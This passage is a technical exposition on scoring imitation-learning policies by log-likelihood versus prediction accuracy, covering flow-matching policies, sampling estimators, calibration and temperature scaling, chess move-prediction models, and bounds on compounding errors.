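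An evaluator can convert a model's error into a log loss in nats by fitting a single spread parameter to its errors on separate held-out recordings. If those errors are typical in size, the loss per dimension is about ½ ln(2πe × mean squared error) for a Gaussian and ln(2e × mean absolute error) for a Laplace distribution. Halving the mean squared error then lowers the Gaussian loss by 0.35 nats per dimension, and halving the mean absolute error lowers the Laplace loss by 0.69.

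### Diffusion and flow-matching policies

Diffusion and flow-matching policies start from random noise and turn it into an action over many small steps. They can represent several ways of doing a task, but they don't output a probability density. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a flow-matching robot model and contrasts it with token-based policies, whose log-probabilities come directly from the softmax.

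In flow matching, the programmer takes a recorded action a and some random noise ε, and blends them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1. The network v receives the blend and must predict the direction from the noise to the action. The loss is the average squared error over random draws of τ and ε:

loss = average of ‖v(τa + (1 − τ)ε, τ, s) − (a − ε)‖²

A diffusion policy usually predicts the added noise instead. As Cowling explains, either loss measures how well the network recovers a recorded action from a noisy copy, averaged over all noise levels. Neither loss measures the error of the final action, and in Cowling's robot experiments the loss and that error moved in opposite directions during training.

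The likelihood does exist for a flow policy. The evaluator runs the flow backwards from the recorded action to the noise z that would have produced it, and tracks how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around that path:

log π(a|s) = log p₀(z) − ∫ (divergence of v) dτ

Here p₀ is the density of the starting noise, and the divergence is the rate at which neighbouring points move apart. If the flow squeezes noise with a spread of 1 into actions with a spread of 0.1, the integral is ln 0.1, so the density rises tenfold and the log-density rises by 2.3 nats.

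The divergence takes the most computation, because calculating it exactly requires a separate differentiation pass for each number in the action at every step of the backward run. A chunk of 50 time steps for a six-jointed arm has 300 numbers, so each step needs 300 passes. Hutchinson's estimator replaces these with one pass in a random direction. According to *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints* (2026), the computation then grows in proportion to the number of dimensions rather than to its square. The estimate is noisy but unbiased, meaning that its average over directions is the exact divergence, so the noise tends to cancel over many recorded actions. For diffusion models, *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) describes the result as typically only approximate, because both the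 learned network and the numerical solution are approximate.

*CrossVLA* describes this calculation as computationally prohibitive, but it is discussing training, which needs likelihoods repeatedly. Training may also need their gradients, which *FLAG* (2026) shows involve second derivatives of the network. Evaluation needs only one likelihood per recorded action. *Carré du champ flow matching* (2025), which studies generative models rather than policies, computes held-out likelihoods this way. The amount of computation is therefore a weaker reason to leave the likelihood out of an evaluation than to avoid it in training.

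A cheaper alternative is a lower bound. McAllister, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Matching Policy Gradients*, use one to train policies from rewards:

bound = log π(a|s) − gap, where the gap is never negative

If the loss weights each noise level correctly, it equals the negative of this bound plus a constant that doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so lowering the loss raises the bound. But the bound can rank policies wrongly, because the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood differs between policies. For example, a policy with a log-likelihood of 2.0 and a gap of 0.5 has a bound of 1.5, while a policy with a log-likelihood of 2.2 and a gap of 0.9 has a bound of only 1.3, even though it gave the recorded action a higher density.

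Many robotics papers substitute the plain loss for the likelihood. *CrossVLA* averages the squared error at four noise levels and drops the factor that would relate it to the bound, so the result isn't in nats. *DEFLECT* (2026) uses a similar substitute and states that this is not the exact log-likelihood. These substitutes may be good enough to guide training, but a report shouldn't present them as log-likelihoods.

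Another method adds fresh noise at each step, so each step has a known Gaussian density. *Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies* (2026) multiplies these densities to get the likelihood of a path from noise to action. This works for actions that the policy generated, because the computer can store the path. A human demonstration has no such path, so computing its likelihood would mean including every path that could lead to the same action.

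### Language-model agents

A language model raises the same difficulty with text. It may reason at length before answering, and it can word an answer in several ways. "Castles", "O-O" and "king to g1" may all be the same chess move. The probability of an action is a sum over every reasoning trace r and every wording u that leads to it:

π(a|s) = Σ P(r|s) × P(u|s, r), over all r and all u that mean a

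Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT*, point out that the probability of an action after one reasoning trace may differ from the agent's overall probability of that action. Suppose 60% of a model's traces favour betting, after which it bets with probability 0.98, and the other 40% favour passing, after which it bets with probability 0.05. Its overall probability of betting is 0.608, for a log-likelihood of −0.50. An evaluator who uses only one trace gets either −0.02 or −3.00. Averaging these logarithms over many traces gives −1.21, which is also wrong. The evaluator has to average the probabilities first and then take the logarithm.

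Cao and colleagues needed action probabilities to measure how predictable their agents were in psychology experiments. They avoided the sum over traces by switching off extended reasoning and making the agent answer with a single number. They added up the probabilities of each number's variants, such as a digit with and without a leading space, and rescaled the totals to sum to 1 over the valid actions. They left out three tasks whose action labels took several tokens, and one model whose interface returned no probabilities. This procedure is sound for agents that run without reasoning, but it can't score an agent that reasons before it acts.

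### Estimating the score by counting samples

When a model's probabilities are unavailable, an evaluator can run it many times on the same input and count how often it gives the recorded action. If m of M samples match, the obvious estimate of the log-likelihood is log(m/M). But a rare action may not appear in the samples at all, which makes both the estimate and the average over all decisions minus infinity. With 100 samples, an action with probability 0.5% is missed 61% of the time, because 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. Reducing the chance of a miss to 1% takes about 920 samples for that one decision.

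van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and efficient log-likelihood estimation with inverse binomial sampling*, show that no estimate from a fixed number of samples can be unbiased. The smoothed version (m + 1)/(M + 1) avoids infinities but flatters the model on rare actions. In the example, the true log-likelihood is −5.30 and the smoothed estimate averages −4.30. The smoothed values also add up to more than 1 across the options. Using (m + 1)/(M + number of options) fixes the total but not the bias.

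Their alternative is to keep sampling until the recorded action appears. If that happens on draw K, the estimate is

−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1))

or zero if the first draw matches. The term 1/k counts only if the first k draws all miss, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The expected total is therefore −Σ (1 − p)ᵏ/k, which is exactly ln p. A single estimate is noisy, with a standard deviation of up to 1.28 nats, but over 1,000 decisions the error of the average shrinks to 0.04 or less.

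The method takes 1/p draws on average, or 200 for the 0.5% action. For an imitator that matches the demonstrator's probabilities, the average number of draws over all decisions equals the number of options, since common actions need few draws. The method works only for discrete actions, and it never stops if the model can't produce the recorded action.

In *TAMING THE CENTAUR(S) WITH LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) compared five language models with Centaur, estimating the five models' probabilities by counting sampled answers. They drew 150 samples for each of 300 human choices in a two-stage gambling task. Every human choice appeared at least once, so they needed no smoothing. But they sampled at temperature 0, which is meant to return the most probable answer every time, so the counts reflect leftover variation between calls rather than the models' ordinary probabilities.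 The researchers say the comparison with Centaur, whose score comes from token probabilities, is descriptive rather than like for like.

### What to report with the score

A complete statement of the score for a robot arm might read, "5.2 nats per time step, summed over six joint angles in radians, at 30 steps a second, given the latest camera image and the previous recorded action, with a minimum spread of 0.01 radians." The same model would score −19.1 if the angles were in degrees. For binned actions, the report should give the bin widths. For discrete actions, it should list the options and describe any rescaling of probabilities over the legal ones.

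Anyone reporting a score should state how much history the model received, whether it saw new observations within a chunk, and whether a language model generated reasoning before the action and, if so, at what temperature. They should also give any smoothing or probability floor, and say whether the number is an exact likelihood, a bound, or an estimate from a stated number of samples.

Reporting a simple baseline's score on the same actions also helps, because the gap in nats between the two scores does not depend on the units used to measure the actions.

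## Log-likelihood and prediction accuracy during training

Accuracy is the share of recorded actions that match the imitator's most probable action. It is also called top-1 accuracy or, in chess, move-matching accuracy. Developers often track it alongside log-likelihood during training, partly because a percentage is easier to explain than a value in nats. The two usually rise together, but one can rise while the other falls.

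A network with random starting weights gives every option roughly the same probability. Its first large gain usually comes from learning how common each action is, because of how training adjusts the logits that softmax turns into probabilities. For one recorded decision, the slope of the log loss with respect to the logit of action b is

π(b|s) − 1 if b is the recorded action, and π(b|s) if it is not

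Each training step raises the logit of the recorded action and lowers the logits of the other actions. If a driver rarely brakes, almost every recorded action lowers the logit for braking, whatever the situation, and these small changes add up. Changes that depend on the situation partly cancel out until the network can distinguish the situations.

In the earlier car log, the brake is on in 5% of entries. Suppose another car's brake lights are visible in 10% of entries, and the driver brakes in 40% of those. In 4% of all entries, the brake lights are visible and the gap to that car is also closing fast, and the driver brakes in 90% of those. An imitator that learned these facts one at a time would score as follows.

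| What the imitator has learned | Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.693 | about 50% |
| How common braking is | 0.199 | 95% |
| Brake lights make braking likelier | 0.122 | 95% |
| A closing gap makes it likelier still | 0.083 | 98.2% |

When the imitator learns about brake lights, its log loss falls by more than a third, but its accuracy doesn't change because not braking is still the more likely action in every situation.

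In chess models trained on human games, likelihood and accuracy also improve together. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, started with a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, and trained additional parts that let a text prompt steer it towards the moves people play. These parts have no effect at first, so training begins from the engine network's predictions. On 127,852 positions from rapid games, the engine network matched 40.8% of human moves and the trained UniMaia matched 55.4%. The average probability assigned to the human's move rose from 30.4% to 41.8%. During development, Siu and Istead made six changes in turn, and five improved both the training loss and a score based on accuracy. The other raised the accuracy score by 0.0017 but also raised the loss by 0.0011.

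Monroe and colleagues trained four small networks on human chess games and reported the log loss and prediction accuracy of each. Three had log losses between 1.418 and 1.420 and accuracies between 54.6% and 54.8%. The fourth had a log loss of 1.387 and an accuracy of 55.4%.

### Why accuracy moves in steps

Accuracy changes only when the recorded action becomes or stops being the model's top prediction. If the probability of a player's recorded move rises from 5% to 35% during training while another move stays at 40%, the loss on the recorded move falls by 1.95 nats, but the prediction is still wrong. If the recorded move then rises to 41% and the other move falls to 39%, the prediction becomes correct, although the loss falls by only another 0.16 nats.

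Log-likelihood changes whenever the probability of a recorded action changes, so its curve on a fixed test set is usually smoother than that of prediction accuracy. It isn't always smoother, because a few actions with probabilities near zero can move the average a lot.

Accuracy also reaches its limit before log loss does. At the fork where the demonstrator goes left 70% of the time, any imitator that assigns left a probability above 50% has the maximum accuracy of 70%, but its log loss is lowest only when that probability is exactly 70%. In general, the highest expected accuracy a model can reach is the average probability of the demonstrator's most likely action.

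### When accuracy rises and likelihood falls

Suppose two checkpoints (saved versions) of the same imitator are tested on the same ten decisions. The early checkpoint predicts six correctly, assigning the recorded action a probability of 0.6 each time, and assigns the recorded action 0.3 on each of the other four. The later checkpoint predicts seven correctly, with a probability of 0.95 each time, but assigns the recorded action only 0.02 on each of the other three.

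| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Total log-likelihood of the hits | 6 × ln 0.6 = −3.06 | 7 × ln 0.95 = −0.36 |
| Total log-likelihood of the misses | 4 × ln 0.3 = −4.82 | 3 × ln 0.02 = −11.74 |
| Average per decision | −0.79 | −1.21 |

Between the two checkpoints, accuracy rose by ten percentage points, but log-likelihood fell by 0.42 nats per decision. The later checkpoint had lower loss on its correct predictions, but three wrong predictions made with high confidence account for 97% of its total loss.

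If the later checkpoint gave its top prediction a probability of 0.95 when it was wrong as well as when it was right, its average confidence was 95% but its accuracy was only 70%. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so this overconfidence is a calibration failure. If the early checkpoint always gave its top prediction a probability of 0.6, its confidence matched its accuracy.

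Training can make a model overconfident because greater certainty still lowers the loss after the model has learned to pick the recorded actions. Suppose a model already gives the recorded action the highest probability in every training example. Its training accuracy is 100% and can't improve, but doubling all the logits turns probabilities of 90% and 10% into about 99% and 1%, which lowers the training loss. On new decisions, some of the model's top choices are wrong, and the extra certainty increases the loss on those mistakes.

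Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, drew attention to this problem in image and document classifiers. They found that a network's depth and width affected its calibration, as did two common training techniques, weight decay and batch normalisation. They called it "a strange phenomenon" that a network's probabilities could get worse while it made fewer classification errors.

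Their finding applies to some current networks more than others. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work showing that large models are often well calibrated after a single pass through a large dataset. In a single pass, every example is new to the model, so overconfidence raises the training loss too. Overconfidence remains common in models that train on the same data many times, and well-calibrated models often lose their calibration during fine-tuning. A robot policy trained repeatedly on 100 demonstrations is therefore more likely to become overconfident than a chess network trained once on each of many millions of positions.

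### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a model that is consistently overconfident or underconfident. After training, the developer divides all the logits by a single positive number, the temperature T. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them sharper. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out decisions, then reports the log loss on a different set. Dividing by T doesn't change the order of the logits, so the most probable action and the accuracy stay the same.

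At the fork, a temperature T of about 2.6 changes the imitator's probabilities from 90/10 to 70/30, which matches how often the demonstrator makes each choice. The log loss falls from 0.765 to 0.611, while accuracy stays at 70%. Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling "surprisingly effective" on most of their datasets, although it has only one adjustable parameter.

Temperature scaling can't repair everything. Suppose the later checkpoint always chose among three options and gave them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, with the recorded action getting 0.02 whenever the top choice was wrong. The best temperature is about 2.5, which changes the probabilities to 0.68, 0.17 and 0.15 and raises the score from −1.21 to −0.84. This is still below the early checkpoint's −0.79. The later checkpoint's top choice is right more often, but its probabilities for the other options are less accurate.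 When its top choice is wrong, it gives the recorded action 0.15 even after rescaling, about half the 0.3 that the early checkpoint gave when it was wrong.

Berta and colleagues separate these two sources of loss:

expected log loss = calibration error + refinement error

The calibration and refinement errors are both calculated by grouping decisions for which the imitator gave the same probabilities. The calibration error is the KL divergence between those probabilities and the observed frequencies of the actions in each group, averaged over the groups. The refinement error is the average entropy of the actions within the groups. It includes the demonstrator's own entropy, plus any loss from giving the same probabilities in situations where the demonstrator's action probabilities differ.

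Suppose a driver always turns left at green lights and right at red ones, and 70% of the lights are green. An imitator that ignores the colour and always gives left a probability of 70% has no calibration error but a refinement error of 0.611 nats. Another imitator gives the correct turn a probability of 90% at each colour. This is too cautious, because the turn it favours is always correct, so it has a calibration error of 0.105 nats and no refinement error. Lowering the temperature can remove almost all of the second imitator's loss, but no change in temperature reduces the first's, because it gives the same probabilities at both colours.

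The refinement error is also the lowest loss that any adjustment of the model's output probabilities could achieve. Berta and colleagues estimate it as the loss after temperature scaling. This estimate may be too high, because temperature scaling is only one kind of adjustment and may not remove all the calibration error.

### When to stop training

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint that scores best on held-out data instead of the last one. In the ten-decision example, that is the early checkpoint if the score is log-likelihood and the later one if it is accuracy.

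Berta and colleagues tracked calibration and refinement errors while training an image classifier. The two errors reached their minimums at different times, and neither was at its minimum when total loss was lowest. They proposed applying temperature scaling after each pass through the data, keeping the checkpoint with the lowest loss after scaling, and correcting that checkpoint's calibration at the end. This lowered test loss across several kinds of network and data. They also proved, for a simplified form of logistic regression, that the two errors reach their minimums at different strengths of regularisation, a penalty that limits overfitting.

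The method should suit imitators that choose among distinct actions, because the same argument applies whether the options are types of object or chess moves. But it requires an extra held-out set for fitting temperatures, and a developer with 50 demonstrations may not have enough data for one.

Stopping training at the highest accuracy makes sense if the imitator will always take its most probable action, since overconfidence doesn't change which action that is. But accuracy on a small test set is imprecise. With 1,000 independent decisions and an accuracy of about 55%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the best of 30 checkpoints may have scored highest by chance. If the imitator instead samples from its probabilities, overconfidence makes it choose less likely actions too rarely. The loss after temperature scaling is then a better guide to when to stop, provided that the imitator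 also uses the fitted temperature when it acts.

A rising held-out loss is therefore not enough to show that an imitator's choices are getting worse. For diffusion policies, whose training loss isn't a likelihood, it is even weaker evidence.

### Evidence from predicting chess moves

Chess research offers large test sets and several models scored on the same positions. One set contains 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. Its creators assembled it to test Allie, a network that reads a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model reads words. They left out positions that came after either player first had less than 30 seconds on the clock, because hurried moves are harder to predict. Monroe and colleagues report these accuracies, each with a margin of 0.1 percentage points:

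| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, medium version | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, small version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Maia | 92 million | 51.6% |

Maia-3 made about 10,600 more correct predictions than Allie with search, so it's clearly better at predicting the move. But the accuracies don't show how much probability either model gave to the 43% or 44% of moves it missed.

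They also understate how much models can still improve. Monroe and colleagues suggest that accuracy on weak and average players may level off at around 50%, because they are inconsistent. Stronger players are more consistent but harder to understand, and larger models improve most at predicting their moves. For very strong players, Maia-3 was up to five percentage points more accurate than the best earlier model without search.

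Maia-2's advantage over Maia is much larger in perplexity than in accuracy, and the accuracy gain also varies with player rating. In the results of Tang and colleagues, Maia-2 gained 0.20 nats per move on players rated up to 1600, but only 0.12 percentage points of accuracy. On players rated over 2000, the gain was again 0.20 nats, but accuracy rose by 0.79 points, more than six times the rise for the lower-rated group.

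In the same experiments, Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 further on the games of selected frequent players, then tested it on new players, giving it only their ratings. It matched 50.1% of moves, fewer than Maia's 51.3%, but its perplexity was better, at 4.83 against Maia's 5.45. Maia was therefore the better choice for guessing a single move, but not for estimating the probabilities of all the moves.

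### Expected accuracy

Siu and Istead report accuracy alongside "expected accuracy", the average probability a model gives to the move the person played. It equals the chance that a move drawn at random from the model's probabilities matches the recorded one. They also trained a second version, UniMaia-Aux, which receives information about the players' clocks and learns to predict other things, such as the result of the game. On the rapid-game positions, the two measures ranked the models differently:

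| Model | Accuracy | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Allie | 55.98% | 43.54% |
| UniMaia | 55.36% | 41.82% |
| UniMaia-Aux | 54.93% | 44.27% |

UniMaia-Aux has the lowest accuracy of the models compared but the highest expected accuracy. On 25,000 positions with varied text prompts, its accuracy was again lower than UniMaia's (54.8% against 55.9%), while its expected accuracy was slightly higher (43.3% against 43.0%).

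Siu and Istead suggest that the additional training improved calibration. That may be true, but expected accuracy can't establish it. Expected accuracy averages probabilities rather than their logarithms, so it isn't a proper score and can increase when a model becomes overconfident. In the ten-decision example, it rises from 48% to 67% as the imitator becomes overconfident and its log-likelihood falls.

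Expected accuracy sets an upper limit on log-likelihood, since an average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average. UniMaia-Aux's expected accuracy on the rapid games is 0.4427, so its log-likelihood there is at most ln 0.4427, or −0.81 nats. It could be much lower if the model gave some recorded moves probabilities near zero. The log losses of UniMaia and UniMaia-Aux, before and after temperature scaling, would show whether calibration had improved.

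### Adding search to an imitator

People often plan several moves ahead, which a network that predicts a move in one step may capture poorly. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added a search that explored 50 lines of play from each position. Its probabilities approximately maximise

Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − λ × KL divergence from the imitator to π

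where Q(s,a) is the search's estimate of how well the game will go after move a. The second term penalises departures from the imitator's probabilities, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers varied it through a setting called c_puct. High values keep the result close to the imitator, and low values favour the moves that the search rates best.

They tested the version of Maia for players rated around 1900, and a Go network that they had trained on professional games.

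| c_puct | Chess accuracy | Chess log loss | Go accuracy | Go log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | 1.440 | 57.8% | 1.388 |
| 10 | 53.6% | 1.429 | 58.1% | 1.362 |
| 5 | 54.0% | 1.422 | 58.3% | 1.359 |
| 2 | 54.3% | 1.418 | 58.5% | 1.362 |
| 1 | 53.8% | 1.443 | 58.1% | 1.391 |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 1.529 | 57.1% | 1.478 |

A moderate amount of search improved both measures in both games. At a c_puct of 1, search still made the model's first guess more accurate, by 0.6 points in chess and 0.3 in Go, but it no longer improved the model's probabilities as a whole. The log loss was 0.003 nats higher than without search in each game, which is within the standard error.

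The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers calculated the two measures from different outputs. They calculated accuracy from how many times the search visited each move. With only 50 lines of play, the search sometimes didn't visit the move the person chose. Visit counts would give that move a probability of zero and an infinite loss, so they calculated the log loss from a smoothed solution to the formula above.

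Playing strength followed a third pattern. The chess network with search scored 88% against the version without search when c_puct was 2 and 94% when it was 0.5, counting draws as half a win. It was strongest at 0.5, where it predicted people's moves worst by both measures.

Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, used search differently, keeping the medium version of Maia-3 fixed and training a small network to adjust the probabilities of its top 16 moves using evaluations from a chess engine. For players rated over 3000, this lowered the log loss from 1.165 to 0.910 and raised accuracy from 61.1% to 68.2%. Giving the model a learned summary of each player's style then lowered the log loss for all players rated over 2500 from 1.070 to 1.066, but accuracy stayed at 62.8%. Carlson's explanation is that style is a preference among reasonable moves, so it shifts probability between them but rarely changes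 which move is most likely.

Much of Matilda's improvement came on moves to which Maia-3 had given low probability. Matilda lowered the log loss by 0.7% when the player chose Maia-3's top-ranked move, and by 4.3% when the player chose a move that Maia-3 had ranked between sixth and sixteenth. Prediction accuracy does not increase when such a move rises from tenth place to third.

### Favourite action or whole distribution

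Accuracy is how often the model's most probable action matches the one the demonstrator took. It is a suitable measure for a chess tutor that shows a student the single most likely mistake, or for an imitator that always plays its most probable move.

Log-likelihood measures the whole distribution, and it matters whenever someone uses the probabilities themselves. When a self-driving car is waiting to join a road, the difference between a 70% and a 99% chance that an approaching driver will brake is important, even though braking is the most likely action in both cases. Good probabilities for less likely actions are also necessary when an imitation model samples its actions.

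Log-likelihood can also help choose which model to use for a prediction. The system in *Predicting Human Chess Moves* selects whichever of its seven models has the highest total log-likelihood on the game so far. The selected model's top move matched the player's next move more often than the top move of the model most confident in its guess, with an improvement of up to 6.6%.

When log-likelihood and accuracy favour different models, a developer can apply temperature scaling to both and compare their log losses again. If the difference in loss disappears, it came mainly from overconfidence or underconfidence, which one extra parameter can correct. If it remains, the model with the lower loss probably assigns better probabilities to actions other than its top prediction, even if that prediction is correct less often.

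## What likelihood on recorded histories implies about the model's own runs

Log-likelihood and accuracy are both calculated on recorded histories, but an imitator that acts for itself has to continue from its own mistakes. If it lets a car drift 20 cm towards the kerb, the camera may show a view that appears nowhere in its training data. Its next steering action is then likely to be worse, taking the car even further from anything in the recordings. Researchers call this "compounding errors", and it is the usual reason for doubting that a good score on recordings means good behaviour.

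### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the harm can grow with the square of the episode's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the probability that the imitator's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the situations the demonstrator meets. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

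imitator's expected cost ≤ demonstrator's expected cost + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that a mistake can ruin. If the first mistake ruins every remaining step and ε is 0.0001, an episode of 1,000 steps has about 48 ruined steps on average, and one of 2,000 steps has about 187, nearly four times as many. If the imitator recovered immediately from each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

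The theorem's worst case can occur. Ross and colleagues cite Kääriäinen's example of a program that predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. By his formula, a program that errs once in 10,000 items when given the correct previous item can make about 47 errors in 1,000 items when given its own predictions instead. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that for some tasks, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid quadratic growth, even when the demonstrator is deterministic. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about cloning in tasks that have no fixed end and give less weight to later costs.

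In many tasks, a mistake does less harm. Ross and colleagues also prove that the extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If a driver can correct a swerve within a second, for example, u is small and the extra loss grows at most in proportion to T. But ε here is the error rate in the situations that the imitator reaches, which a score on recordings doesn't measure. Their training method, DAgger, addresses this by letting the imitator act, asking the demonstrator what it would have done in each situation, and adding the answers to the training data.

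Both theorems measure error by counting disagreements, so they are uninformative about unpredictable demonstrators. At the fork where the demonstrator goes left 70% of the time, an imitator with the same probabilities picks a different turn from the demonstrator 42% of the time. A guarantee based on log-likelihood doesn't penalise such an imitator.

### From loss per step to whole episodes

If the demonstrator and the imitator act in the same environment, its terms cancel here too, and the ratio of a trajectory's two probabilities depends only on the policies:

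log [P(trajectory | demonstrator) / P(trajectory | imitator)] = Σ log [p(aₜ|sₜ) / π(aₜ|sₜ)]

Averaged over the demonstrator's trajectories, the left side is the KL divergence between whole trajectories. Each term on the right becomes the imitator's excess log loss at that step, meaning its log loss minus the demonstrator's entropy. For episodes of T steps, this gives

KL divergence between trajectories = T × average excess log loss per step

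This identity is the chain rule for KL divergence. Its right side involves only situations that the demonstrator reached, yet its left side compares the demonstrator's episodes with the imitator's own runs. This works because the imitator starts in the same situations as the demonstrator and can reach unfamiliar ones only by taking an action that the demonstrator rarely or never takes in a familiar one. Giving probability to such actions leaves less for the actions that the demonstrator does take, which lowers the imitator's score.

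Pinsker's inequality turns the divergence into a statement about behaviour:

total variation distance ≤ √(KL divergence / 2)

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any event, such as reaching the destination or hitting the kerb. It ranges from 0 to 1. For episodes of 1,000 steps, the bound is as follows.

| Excess log loss per step | KL divergence per episode | Total variation distance |
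|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | at most 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 1 | at most 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 10 | no guarantee |

The formula gives 2.24 in the last row, which is uninformative because the quantity it bounds can't exceed 1. If the demonstrator reaches its destination in 95% of episodes, an imitator in the first row must reach it in at least 73%, and one in the second row in at least 24%.

If the demonstrator is deterministic, its entropy is zero and the excess equals the log loss. The probability that the imitator takes the demonstrator's action at every step of the episode is then at least e^(−total log loss). This improves the first two bounds to 0.10 and 0.63.

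Adding the divergences across steps before taking the square root gives a tighter bound than adding the per-step distances. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) accumulates the total variation distance from each step. In the first row of the table, Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance at 0.0071 per step, which adds up to 7.1 over 1,000 steps. This bound is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1. Adding the divergences first gives a bound of 0.22.

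Errors still accumulate under the better calculation. At an excess of 0.0001 nats per step, the bound on total variation distance reaches 1 at 20,000 steps and no longer guarantees anything. If each step can cost up to 1, total cost can differ by as much as T times the total variation distance, or about 220 in the first row.

Imitation models are rarely accurate enough for the guarantee to be useful. Of the four small chess networks that Monroe and colleagues compared, three had log losses about 0.031 nats per move higher than the fourth's. Even if the fourth imitated people perfectly, the other three would have a divergence of about 1.2 nats over 40 moves, and Pinsker's inequality would only limit their total variation distance from human play to at most 0.79. The networks may play much more like people than that bound guarantees, but we can't establish this from their likelihoods alone.

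### What the guarantee needs

The evaluator has to know the demonstrator's entropy, which is rarely possible, and measure the log loss very precisely. If the loss varies between decisions with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, reducing the standard error to 0.0001 nats takes 25 million independent decisions.

The imitator also has to receive the information that the demonstrator acted on. Suppose a driver brakes for pedestrians whom the imitator's camera can't see. The driver brakes on 10% of approaches to a crossing, and nothing in the camera's view predicts which ones. An imitator that brakes at random 10% of the time gets the best possible score for its inputs, so its excess appears to be zero. But no pedestrian in the recordings gets hit, because the driver brakes at the right times, while the imitator usually fails to brake when someone is crossing. The excess should be measured against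 the demonstrator's entropy given everything it acted on. That entropy is zero here, so the imitator's excess is large.

The environment must respond as it did during the recordings, with the same tyres, traffic and delays. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) broke this condition in a simulation of a two-armed robot. The training scenes contained six irrelevant cubes with fixed colours and positions, which changed in the test scenes. An imitator that used the cubes as landmarks could score well on held-out recordings of the original scenes and still fail when the cubes changed.

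Finally, the guarantee applies only if the imitator samples its actions from the probabilities that the evaluator scored. If the 70/30 imitator instead always takes its most probable action, it never turns right over ten forks, whereas the demonstrator turns right at least once in 97% of such journeys.

### Learning rates for the log loss

The guarantee so far assumes that the imitator's excess is known, but the size of that excess depends on the number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe a 2024 result by Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra on behavioural cloning with the log loss. If the policies the imitator can choose from include the demonstrator's and are simple enough to learn, the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's and demonstrator's distributions over whole trajectories falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrated episodes.

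The squared Hellinger distance compares square roots of probabilities:

squared Hellinger distance = Σ (√P − √Q)², summed over all trajectories

P and Q are a trajectory's probabilities under the demonstrator and the imitator. The squared Hellinger distance lies between 0 and 2 and never exceeds the KL divergence, so a small excess log loss guarantees a small Hellinger distance. The reverse isn't true, because an imitator can behave almost perfectly and still have a terrible log-likelihood. For example, if an imitator matches its demonstrator except that it never makes a manoeuvre found in 1% of the demonstrator's episodes, its KL divergence is infinite, but its squared Hellinger distance is about 0.01 and its total variation distance is exactly 0.01.

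*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) summarises work by Foster et al. as showing that longer episodes may do no harm when training minimises the log loss. This is compatible with the T²ε in the quadratic theorem, which holds the error rate per step fixed as episodes get longer. In practice that rate can fall, because longer demonstrations contain more decisions to learn from. If one rule governs every step, ten times as many steps per episode may cut the error rate to about a tenth, leaving the chance of a mistake per episode roughly unchanged. If every step needs its own rule, the extra length brings no such benefit.

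Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a 1/n rate for the KL divergence itself, but for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that the demonstrator seems to pursue and derives a policy from it. With four times as many demonstrations, the excess over the best available policy's divergence falls to about a quarter. This halves Pinsker's bound if the best available policy matches the demonstrator. The result also covers cases where no available policy matches the demonstrator, but the divergence then approaches that of the best available policy, which may still be too large to guarantee anything. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and unlike behavioural cloning, the method needs access to the environment or a model of it.

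### Continuous actions

These guarantees depend on the imitator sometimes taking exactly the demonstrator's action, or at least on the two distributions overlapping. A chess network can play the same move as a person, but a steering model almost never outputs exactly the recorded angle. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a learner can estimate a smooth function from n exact examples with an error of about 1/n and still miss the exact value on a new input with probability 1. However small the errors are, ε in the T²ε theorem is then 1, the total variation distance is 1, and the KL divergence is infinite.

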